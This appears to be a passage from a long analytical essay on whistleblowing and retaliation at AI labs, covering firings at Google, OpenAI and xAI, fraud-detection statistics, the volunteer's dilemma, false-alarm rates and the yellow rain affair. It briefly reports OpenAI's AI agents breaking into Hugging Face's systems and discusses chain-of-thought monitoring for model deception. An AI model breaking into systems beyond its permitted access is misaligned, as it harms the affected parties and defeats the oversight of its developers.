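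A stock market listing could give a lab's insiders another way to report dangers. Nolan notes that companies must describe their risks to investors before they go public. If a lab misled its shareholders about a danger, an insider could report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and might qualify for protection as a securities whistleblower. The Supreme Court has also held that one of the main laws against retaliation at listed companies covers their contractors' employees, which could help some paid evaluators. But securities law protects investors, and a company has not deceived them if it candidly discloses a risk, even one as severe as human extinction.

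### How much do insiders reveal?

The best evidence on how much wrongdoing insiders expose comes from studies of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with exposing about 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed more than the SEC did. Ganz and Koch quote a law review article saying that whistleblowers reveal 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. The whistleblower figure may be higher than the one for employees because it covers different kinds of fraud or includes tips from people outside the company.

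These percentages leave out fraud that nobody discovered. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated how much fraud goes undiscovered by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm, in 2002. Its clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, investors and journalists all had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. Fraud that had begun before the collapse was therefore discovered much more often at these companies than at others. If the extra scrutiny found every fraud, and Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the difference implies that only about a third of frauds are discovered in normal times. The scrutiny must have missed some, so the true share is probably lower.

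Together, the two studies suggest that employees expose very roughly one fraud in 20. Insiders at AI labs might do better, since some are employed to look for dangers and hundreds have already signed public letters. But they might do worse, because a researcher who sees a worrying test result has to judge how dangerous the next model will be, whereas an accountant who finds a false invoice knows it is illegal.

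Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. In the first study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where American law often lets whistleblowers keep a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The EU's AI Office pays no rewards, and SB 53 doesn't provide for any. A similar scheme for AI would be hard to design, because when an insider helps prevent a disaster, there is no recovered money to share.

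## How often are people punished for raising concerns?

Nobody knows how often AI companies punish people who raise concerns. Since 2020, Google, OpenAI and xAI have parted with at least seven people who had pressed for safer or more ethical AI. Google and OpenAI said they had other reasons, usually the mishandling of confidential information. In studies of other workplaces, between about a fifth and four-fifths of people who reported wrongdoing said they suffered for it. The share depended largely on whom the researchers asked and how.

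### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 they wrote a paper with outside academics, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It warned that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text and write so fluently that readers think the models understand what they write. That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

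Gebru replied with conditions, such as learning who had criticised the paper, and wrote that if they were not met, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent an angry email about the company's diversity efforts to an internal mailing list. On 2 December Google wrote back that it accepted her resignation immediately, citing the email to the list. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

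Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper overlooked relevant work and that Gebru had submitted it for approval a day before the deadline instead of two weeks. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google applied a stricter standard to Gebru than it applied to her colleagues.

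Mitchell then searched her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, according to press reports. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and fired her in February, accusing her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Both descriptions could be true, because someone may break a security rule to gather evidence of mistreatment. Outsiders can't tell whether Google would have fired an employee who copied the same files for another purpose.

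### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. After a security incident, he wrote a memo warning that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, and shared it with members of the board. By his account, OpenAI gave him a formal warning for doing so.

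OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company accused him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking confidential information. Most of the details come from Aschenbrenner himself, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document on safety planning, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

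Office politics may also have contributed to the firing. The Decoder describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. If OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner because of that alliance, an outsider could easily mistake the firing for retaliation over the memo.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Kim was an engineer on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He left in September 2025 and now heads an AI safety think tank. In June 2026 he sued xAI, alleging that it had fired him illegally for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that he says he warned the company repeatedly, including about discriminatory bias.

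*xAI Fired an Engineer Who Raised the Alarm over Grok's Safety* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that Kim complained because he feared Grok could stir up discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. His lawyers argue that he was proved right when Grok compared itself to Hitler, after which he worked on reassessing its political bias.

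Grok's outburst is good evidence that Kim was right to worry, but not that he lost his job because of his warnings. A complaint presents only the plaintiff's side. Kim filed his a few days before xAI's parent company, SpaceX, was due to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity would have been especially damaging. He also left before California's SB 53 came into force, so he has to rely on older law.

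Still, the lawsuit could reveal more than the disputes at Google and OpenAI have, because each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. A judge or jury might then see what xAI's managers wrote to one another before Kim left. But employers often settle such cases on confidential terms, and then the public learns very little.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

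On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate how the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that July.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the break-in. METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. An outside evaluator can't investigate an accident from public information alone, so someone in Korbak's position must constantly decide how much to share.

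Korbak and Balesni also worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can search these steps for signs of deception or other misbehaviour, but this is reliable only if the steps reflect what the model is doing. Korbak had studied why this monitoring worked less well on OpenAI's Astra models, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving it. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

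On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it, they deny that they were behind an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and point out that the article had undermined their efforts to limit such designs. They also mention a rumour about a leaked board memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

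Each of them has a separate explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). According to the letter, he tried to follow the company's policies during an unprecedented investigation, while OpenAI was still working out what those policies were.

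Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and the executive's messages kept arriving in her inbox. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni's work on monitoring involved people at other companies. He says he kept his managers informed, coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term commercial interests.

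OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but did not describe any of them or connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

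OpenAI could have good reasons for saying so little. Employers often avoid discussing former staff in public, and explaining what somebody leaked can repeat the leak. Strict rules can also help outside evaluation, because a company that doesn't trust its employees to respect limits will probably give evaluators less access. But without details, outsiders can't check whether the violations were serious or whether OpenAI treats other employees the same way.

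More details came out later in October. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says the three fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) says OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. The chats were set to delete messages automatically, which is weak evidence of a leak because many people use that setting for ordinary privacy. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

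On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. The lawmakers wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight is in place.

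Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three and that it cited their handling of information. By their own account, Korbak and Balesni were in close contact with outsiders, and Wang opened an email she shouldn't have seen. The two sides disagree about what the three shared, whether OpenAI's rules clearly forbade it, and whether the company would have fired less troublesome people for the same conduct. The three say they were doing their jobs and do not claim to have blown the whistle, so if OpenAI did punish them unfairly, it may have been for their views or contacts rather than for any report.

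### Why these cases give no rate

The rate of punishment is unknown because nobody has counted how many people at these companies have raised serious concerns since 2020. If ten had, seven punishments would be a rate of 70%, and if 10,000 had, the rate would be 0.07%.

People who raise concerns without being punished rarely make the news. If a manager thanks an engineer for a warning and delays a release, neither has much reason to call a journalist. Constantin mentions two OpenAI employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The warning became public only after the break-in. Without the break-in, these two would be missing from any count of people who raised concerns. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks at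 Anthropic are easier to count because they spoke publicly. They agreed with much of Jacob Coxon's warning and, at least at first, kept their jobs.

The seven cases also leave out milder punishments, such as denying someone a promotion, moving them to another project or paying them to leave quietly. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which executives lose interest in a safety or ethics team, gradually cut its funding and then break it up after members speak out. People who complained can lose their team this way without being fired.

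Some of the seven may not belong in the count. An employee usually has to share information to raise a concern with an outsider, so the same act can be both a warning and a breach of confidentiality. Suppose 30% of a company's employees have broken a rule about information, such as by forwarding a file to a personal account. If the company searches only its critics' phones and files, it will find violations by about 30% of them and none by anyone else. It could then truthfully announce that everyone it fired had broken a rule, even though they would still have their jobs if they had not criticized it.

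To distinguish retaliation from ordinary discipline, an investigator would have to compare critics with other employees who broke the same rule. Le Roux's remark about Google's approval process was an informal version of such a comparison. OpenAI could make a better one possible by publishing, without names, how many people it has investigated for sharing information in recent years and what happened to them.

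### Rates from other workplaces

Researchers have estimated how often people are punished in fields where they could find people who had raised concerns. *Consequences of Whistleblowing for the Whistleblower in Misconduct in Science Cases* (Research Triangle Institute, 1995) reports a survey done for the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research. Two larger surveys of government employees appear in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), by a team led by A. J. Brown, and *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), by the US Merit Systems Protection Board.

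| Survey | Who answered | Whose experiences the rate covers | Share reporting punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research misconduct, 1995 | 68 whistleblowers | People who had accused a researcher of misconduct | 69% |
| Australian public servants, 2008 | 7,663 people, 33% of those invited | People who had reported wrongdoing outside their normal duties | 22% |
| US federal employees, 2011 | About 42,000 people, 58% of those invited | People who thought others had identified them as the source of a report | About a third |

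The rate for American scientists is about three times the rate for Australian public servants, but the two aren't directly comparable. The scientists had made formal accusations against other researchers, often people they worked with, while many of the public servants had reported something less serious to their own manager. The studies also used different definitions of punishment. The 69% includes people whose colleagues pressed them to drop the allegation or accused them of something in return, as well as people who lost their jobs.

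With only 68 answers, sampling error alone means the true figure for research misconduct could be anywhere from about 58% to 80%. Non-response could skew the estimate further, because people with a grievance may be more likely than average to fill in a questionnaire, or less likely if they don't want to think about the matter again.

Surveys of current staff also miss anyone the employer has driven out. Suppose that of 100 people who report wrongdoing, 20 lose their jobs, 20 receive a lesser punishment, and 60 are not punished. A survey of the 80 who remain would find no dismissals and a punishment rate of 25%, although the true rate is 40%.

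Surveys of American businesses have given less consistent results. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a non-profit that regularly surveys employees, found that 21% of those who reported misconduct in 2013 experienced retaliation, compared with 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Changes in the questions or in how the organisation recruited respondents could explain much of the rise, since employers probably did not become almost four times as likely to retaliate in seven years.

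An insider who takes a serious warning outside a frontier lab is more like the accusers in the 1995 survey than like a public servant who reports a false expense claim to a manager. The higher figures are therefore more relevant, though they don't directly measure the risk to AI researchers. Researchers are easier to replace in some roles than in others, and many can find another well-paid job within weeks. But there are only a few frontier labs, so a bad reputation at one may hurt a researcher's chances at the others.

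There are also indirect signs that lab employees fear being punished. Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. By contrast, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI had endorsed that letter, so signing it carried little risk.

### How punishment keeps witnesses quiet

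Firing one person can silence many others. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Even if OpenAI fired her for a good reason, her former colleagues may become more cautious because they don't know what happened.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann, shows how much this caution can matter. Suppose n employees all see the same danger. Each gains b if anyone reports it, but whoever reports loses c, which is smaller than b. Every witness would rather report than let the danger continue, but would prefer that somebody else report it.

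If the witnesses can't coordinate, each has to guess what the others will do. Let q be the probability that any one of them stays silent. A witness who reports gets b − c for certain. A witness who stays silent gets b unless all n − 1 others are silent too, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. If reporting were the better choice, everyone would report, and then nobody would need to. The chances therefore settle where the two choices are equally good:

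b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Nobody reports if all n witnesses stay silent, which has a probability of qⁿ:

Chance of silence = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

| Witnesses | Cost is 10% of the benefit | Cost is 30% | Cost is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 9% | 36% |
| 5 | 6% | 22% | 53% |
| 10 | 8% | 26% | 57% |
| 100 | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A single witness would always report the danger, because the benefit of reporting is larger than the harm to the witness. If the harm is 30% of the benefit and there are two witnesses, each reports with a probability of 70%. With ten witnesses, each reports only about 13% of the time, since one of the other nine might do it, and the danger goes unreported in about a quarter of cases.

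Punishment discourages reporting by raising the loss a witness expects from it. Suppose a witness values stopping the danger at 100 points, would lose 10 points to the time and stress of reporting, and would lose another 100 if fired. If witnesses think they have a 20% chance of being fired, the expected loss from reporting is 10 + 20, or 30 points. If a well-publicised firing raises their estimate to 50%, the expected loss becomes 60 points. With ten witnesses, the chance that nobody reports then rises from 26% to 57%. If they think the chance of being fired is 90%, the expected loss equals the benefit, and nobody has a reason to report.

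The model assumes that everyone recognises the danger, knows how many others have seen it, and stands to gain and lose the same amounts. It also assumes that they decide separately, that a single report is enough, and that they care only about the result, which leaves out researchers who feel a duty to speak up whatever others do. In practice, reporting may be safer in a group, because a company will find it harder to fire ten people than one. Managers who would ignore one complaint may also listen to several.

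Experiments have supported only part of the model. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith had people play the game for money in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017). Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, the opposite of its prediction. The table therefore probably exaggerates the danger of having many witnesses. The effect of making reporting more dangerous doesn't depend on group size, and few people would report more readily as the danger increased.

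Witnesses can also escape the dilemma if everyone knows whose job it is to report, because that person can't expect anyone else to do it and the others can safely leave it to them. OpenAI had come close to such an arrangement by making Korbak responsible for dealing with METR. If his account of the dismissal is right, any successor has good reason to tell METR less.

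## How often are alarms false, and what do they cost?

If seriously harmful projects are rare, most alarms will be false, even if the people raising them seldom make mistakes. Investigators in other fields confirm between about 1% and two-thirds of the reports they receive, depending largely on what they count as confirmation. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a private question, but it can do a lot if it starts with a public accusation.

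### When harmful projects are rare

In this invented example, 20 out of 20,000 research projects are seriously harmful. A group of watchers catches 15% of the harmful projects and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 203 alarms, of which only three are correct, a precision of 1.5%.

For half of the alarms to be right, the group could wrongly flag only three harmless projects, or about one in 6,700.

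Having someone else check each alarm would be easier. Suppose a second reviewer examines the evidence from scratch and upholds 80% of the justified alarms but only 5% of the false ones. The table shows how precision depends on this check and on how common harmful projects are.

| Harmful projects, out of 20,000 | Justified alarms | False alarms | Precision | Precision after a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
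| 20 | 3 | 200 | 1.5% | 19% |
| 200 | 30 | 198 | 13% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 300 | 180 | 63% | 96% |

The second check removes 95% of the false alarms, but it also lowers coverage from 15% to 12%. It works this well only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the watchers'. If the reviewer and the watchers all rely on the same misleading abstract, the reviewer will uphold far more than 5% of the false alarms.

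Precision also depends on how common the problem being monitored is. Missing consent details are much more common than projects that could get people killed, which helps explain how ethics flags at NeurIPS could reach a precision of 39–65%.

### Adding more watchers

Now suppose that 50 people look at every project, and that each has a 5% chance of detecting a harmful one and a 1% chance of accusing a harmless one. If they judge independently, at least one of them will detect a given harmful project 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), but at least one will accuse a given harmless project 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Among the same 20,000 projects, they would catch about 18 of the 20 harmful ones and accuse nearly 7,900 harmless ones.

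The community could wait until several people have independently raised the same concern:

| Accusers needed | Harmful projects caught, out of 20 | Harmless projects accused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 7,892 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 14 | 1,787 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 9 | 276 | 3% |
| 4 | 5 | 32 | 13% |

Requiring three accusers instead of one halves the number of harmful projects caught but eliminates more than 96% of the false accusations, provided the accusers have not influenced one another. If fifty people share the same alarming post, their evidence is closer to that of one accuser than to that of 50.

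### When the most alarmed person decides

Anyone with a social media account can publish an accusation, so a community can't easily require three accusers before an accusation becomes public. If 49 researchers think a project is harmless and one thinks it is monstrous, that one researcher decides whether the public hears an accusation.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises when any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone. It can lead to harmful disclosures as well as false alarms. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference.

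In their model, each of N people estimates the value of acting, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose acting would do harm. If each person has a probability p of mistakenly thinking it would do good, the probability that somebody acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance p that any one person acts is about 16%. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 82% with ten. This happens because the group's action depends on its highest estimate, even though nobody in the model is selfish and the average estimate is unbiased.

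Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways to achieve this. One is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can resolve many misunderstandings, but the people involved may not know about one another, and sharing the evidence may spread a dangerous method.

Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for the curse. Before acting, they should assume that they are the most enthusiastic person in the group and ask whether acting would still be worthwhile. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever they estimate the action's value to be above 0. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1.

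The third remedy is to let the group decide, for example by following an existing law or holding a vote. Members who disagree with the decision can keep their opinion but don't act on it. With five people in the example above, a majority vote would reduce the chance of a harmful decision from 58% to about 3%. Scientists have occasionally shown this kind of restraint. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the following February, when scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar.

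Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, is an awkward case for this proposal because most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They also concede that more conformity would make things worse if a group is already too reluctant to act.

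That concession matters a great deal for AI. Retaliation and the volunteer's dilemma already discourage people inside frontier labs from speaking up, so asking them to defer to their colleagues would probably suppress justified warnings. More deference would probably help on social media, where thousands of people can accuse a stranger with almost no effort or risk. The idea is also open to abuse. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people often cite the curse to stop somebody else from acting.

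### How many reports hold up elsewhere

Companies provide the largest set of figures. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells systems for handling such reports. At the median organisation, investigators found 44% of the allegations they resolved to be at least partly correct. The rate was 8% or below at a tenth of organisations and 83% or above at another tenth.

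The median substantiation rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. Investigators can't easily question an anonymous reporter, and at the median organisation only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. Investigators substantiated 74% of reports about data privacy but only 16% of those about retaliation, perhaps because a data leak leaves records, while proving retaliation requires establishing a manager's motives.

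Accusations against scientists show how much the rate depends on how success is defined. In federally funded health research, universities and other institutions normally investigate first, and the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reviews their work. ORI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 177 matters closed that year. ORI closed 50 of them because it had too little evidence for a full investigation. It agreed with the institution that no misconduct had occurred in 43 others, and made its own finding of misconduct in only two.

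ORI declined to pursue the remaining 82. The institution had found misconduct in every one, so ORI's decision doesn't mean the accusations failed. ORI decided either that its own finding wasn't warranted or that the institution had already done enough. The 2024 figures below come from a summary by Martin and Merrill (2026).

| What counts as confirmed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ORI's own findings, out of all closed matters | 6 of 119 (5%) | 2 of 177 (1%) |
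| Findings by ORI or the institution, out of all closed matters | 49 of 119 (41%) | 84 of 177 (47%) |
| Findings by ORI or the institution, out of full investigations | 49 of 80 (61%) | 84 of 127 (66%) |

People could quote the 1% to argue that scientists make reckless accusations, or the 66% to defend them, but neither figure covers every allegation. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) received 713 allegations in 2024 but opened only 117 cases, according to its *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025).

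ORI's own findings fell from six to two even though institutions confirmed a larger share of accusations. ORI may have made fewer findings because of how it used its staff. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* notes that the office listed about two dozen people in March 2025 and went through a turbulent period as the government laid off thousands of federal workers.

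### Why "unsubstantiated" does not mean "false"

A report that an investigator can't confirm isn't necessarily false. ORI makes a finding only if misconduct is more likely than not, so it should make no finding when the evidence suggests a 45% chance that a scientist invented data. Across 100 such cases, about 45 of the accusations would be true.

NAVEX tries to separate the two by excluding cases with insufficient information. But this can make reports look more reliable than the evidence warrants. Suppose investigators substantiate 35 of 100 reports, reject 45 and lack the information to decide the other 20. The published substantiation rate would be 35 out of 80, or 44%, although investigators confirmed only 35% of all reports.

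Investigators may also work for the organisation under suspicion, or find that harmful conduct broke no rule. Warnings about AI are harder still to judge because the harm may not have happened yet. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, an investigator could easily have dismissed the two employees' complaints about poor monitoring during tests. If a lab releases a model and no accident follows, the people who warned about it will look wrong even if the risk was real.

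### Yellow rain

In the 1980s, scientists spent years testing one very serious alarm. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia. The charge implied that Moscow was breaking two treaties, according to *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001). Hmong refugees, whose ethnic group had fought alongside the Americans in Laos, described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that made people vomit blood and die. They brought out leaves with yellow spots, and a laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding toxins called trichothecenes in several samples.

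*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how the case weakened. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was the leading critic of the charge. In January 1982 a British government scientist looked at a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries found the same in at least 100 samples. American officials then treated this evidence against the charge as evidence of Soviet cunning. They suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to carry the poison into people's lungs, and one analyst called it a "very clever, clever mixture".

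In April 1983 Meselson brought together 35 government and university experts in fields from toxicology to botany. One of them suggested calling Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, and Seeley recognised the spots as bee faeces. The next year, Seeley and Meselson went to Thailand and saw a swarm, flying almost too high to notice, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Chinese scientists had described the same thing in 1977, after villagers in Jiangsu feared that aircraft were spraying poison.

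Other laboratories could not confirm that the toxins were present. A US Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from the sites of alleged attacks and found none of the toxins. The Minnesota laboratory had previously worked with large amounts of the same toxins, so traces could have contaminated its samples. Repeating the tests there might then have reproduced the error, which is why the independent checks mattered.

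From late 1983, a team from the State and Defense Departments interviewed the witnesses again. A man who had described an attack seen "with his own eyes" now said that others had told him about it. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks over seven months and found no medical confirmation of any. In 1985 it told Washington that the information from Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that the government never publicly acknowledged these findings and repeated the charge in 1987. The government had still not withdrawn the charge by 2021, according to ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021).

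### What remains disputed

Not everyone accepts that the alarm was false. In *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, Katz and Singer reviewed 8,529 pages of declassified documents and scored each type of evidence for its reliability and its fit with each explanation. They concluded in 2007 that the evidence strongly supported the claim that chemical or biological weapons had been used, but did not settle the matter. Rebecca Katz was a consultant to the State Department, which had made the original charge, and Meselson was defending a position he had held for 25 years.

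Katz and Singer disagree with Meselson and Robinson about which witnesses to trust. Katz and Singer prefer testimony from before 1983, because refugees later learned that claiming to be a victim had advantages. They also found that over 60% of the attacks reported from 1979 to 1982 were consistent with other intelligence, such as known flight paths. Meselson and Robinson prefer the later interviews, because the early interviewers asked leading questions and met only people whom interpreters had selected as eyewitnesses.

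The two sides also disagree about the blood and urine tests. Katz and Singer write that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that every control sample, taken from people who had not reported an attack, was negative. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 military report in which 24 of 146 controls tested positive. If that is right, the tests could not distinguish victims from other people. But both groups have 146 people, so one account may have mislabelled its group.

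The bee explanation also doesn't explain Haig's similar accusations about Afghanistan, or the samples that tested positive but contained no pollen. *Ignorance as Bias* (Hillmer and Yang, 2017) takes no side on whether anyone used such weapons and calls for further study.

The yellow spots were almost certainly bee faeces, and the evidence that they carried a Soviet toxin is very weak. It is harder to rule out that somebody used another chemical in some of the hundreds of alleged attacks, although Meselson and Robinson point out that nobody ever recovered a chemical shell or rocket. The Hmong were certainly under attack and many were ill, so some witnesses could have reported real deaths but mistaken their cause.

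### The price of a false alarm

A false accusation can damage a person's reputation or career before anyone has checked it. Sören Auer nearly did this to NeurIPS authors he wrongly suspected of cheating. People who question an alarm can suffer too. Chester Mirocha, whose Minnesota laboratory had reported the toxins, said Meselson, who questioned the yellow rain alarm, was working "not as a scientist, but as a politician", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*.

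False alarms may also drive researchers away from useful subjects. Some reviewers at ACL Rolling Review flagged papers just for dealing with a sensitive topic, so someone building a hate speech detector is more likely to be flagged than someone studying grammar. This effect is hard to measure because a project that nobody starts leaves no record. It may be strongest among people who study misuse to prevent it.

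Repeated false alarms make people less likely to respond to the next one. At a precision of 1.5%, an editor who investigates 50 alarms has nearly a 50% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may then stop looking carefully. Meselson and Robinson warn that badly handled allegations endanger the credibility of later investigations. The Soviet Union did have a huge illegal biological weapons programme, though they know of no evidence that it included trichothecenes. Anyone who dismissed American accusations because of yellow rain would have been wrong about that programme.

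### The price of silence

A community that demands strong proof before it acts will miss real dangers. *Weapons of War or Ravages of Nature?* (1992) describes this problem in weapons investigations. If investigators require proof beyond reasonable doubt, some violators "will literally get away with murder", but if they accept weaker proof, they will condemn some innocent countries. Better evidence, such as a second laboratory's test, can reduce both kinds of error.

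Companies seem to lose more when employees stay silent than when they make groundless reports. Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), and summarised an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies that used their reporting systems one standard deviation more had 6.9% fewer lawsuits pending over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. They did not have noticeably more employees complaining to regulators.

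This doesn't prove that reporting prevented the lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and behave better. But if frequent reports were mainly a sign of trouble, companies with more reports should face more lawsuits. The results also concern private reports to managers, where a mistake usually leads to an investigation and some bad feeling, so they are weaker evidence for encouraging public accusations.

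The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the first example, the watchers raised 200 false alarms for every three justified ones. Their work is worthwhile only if a justified alarm prevents, on average, more than 67 times as much harm as a false one causes. If people act on only one justified alarm in ten, the harm that acting on an alarm prevents has to be more than 670 times as great as the harm a false one causes. A project that could kill many people would easily meet that standard if a false alarm meant an afternoon spent finding consent forms, but a project with a minor privacy problem would not meet it if a false alarm could end somebody's career.

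Researchers therefore need much weaker evidence to justify asking a question privately than to justify making a public accusation. But asking privately gives a dishonest team time to hide evidence, and the recipient may do nothing. A warning about LAION-5B, for example, went unanswered for seven months. If the harm could become irreversible in the meantime, waiting for a second opinion may be worse than raising a false alarm.

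## Could researchers detect a project that is kept secret?

Researchers have occasionally worked out from public evidence that a secret project existed, but rarely in time to stop it. Projects can also stay hidden even when many people know about them. About 60 people outside He Jiankui's team knew or suspected that he was trying to create gene-edited babies, and none is known to have reported him to an authority before the first births in 2018.

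### A gap in the journals

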